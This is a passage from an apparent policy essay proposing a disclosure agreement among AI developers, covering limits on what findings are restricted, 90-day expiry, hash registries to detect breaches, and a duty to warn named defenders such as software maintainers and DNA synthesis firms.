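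The agreement should cover only methods and artefacts that mainly help attackers. Members should stay free to announce that a capability exists and how advanced it is, and to report problems with their own or each other's models. These limits would weaken the objection that conformity protects powerful groups, because a company could not use the agreement to hide its failures. They should also reduce leaks, since few employees want to publicise instructions that would help attackers.

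The agreement also needs an end date for the restriction on each finding. Given the replication lags so far, 90 days would be a reasonable first period, after which a majority could vote to extend it. The restriction should end immediately if an outsider publishes the method. With an end date, discoverers give up less by staying silent, and they can register a cryptographic hash of the finding on the first day to prove priority later. An end date also makes commercial secrecy harder to disguise, because members would have to give a reason each time they renewed the restriction.

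Members need a way to detect breaches. Anyone can see a published paper, but a member might secretly use a competitor's warning to improve its own models. A registry of hashes could show whether that member had the idea before it received the warning. A record of who opened each warning would narrow the search for the source of a leak. Independent evaluators could check both records without passing one company's secrets to another. Altman has promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, though nobody has yet given them this task. If a member broke the rules, the others could cut off its access to future warnings without going to court.

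Finally, members should have a duty to tell defenders. The agreement would name the recipients in advance, such as software maintainers, DNA synthesis companies or government testers, and each would receive only the details needed to prepare. The duty would need careful wording, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a legal obligation to report to regulators. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument, since they would have to make those reports, but the incentive is real. Developers could reduce the problem by separating a quick technical warning to defenders from any later investigation of who was at fault.
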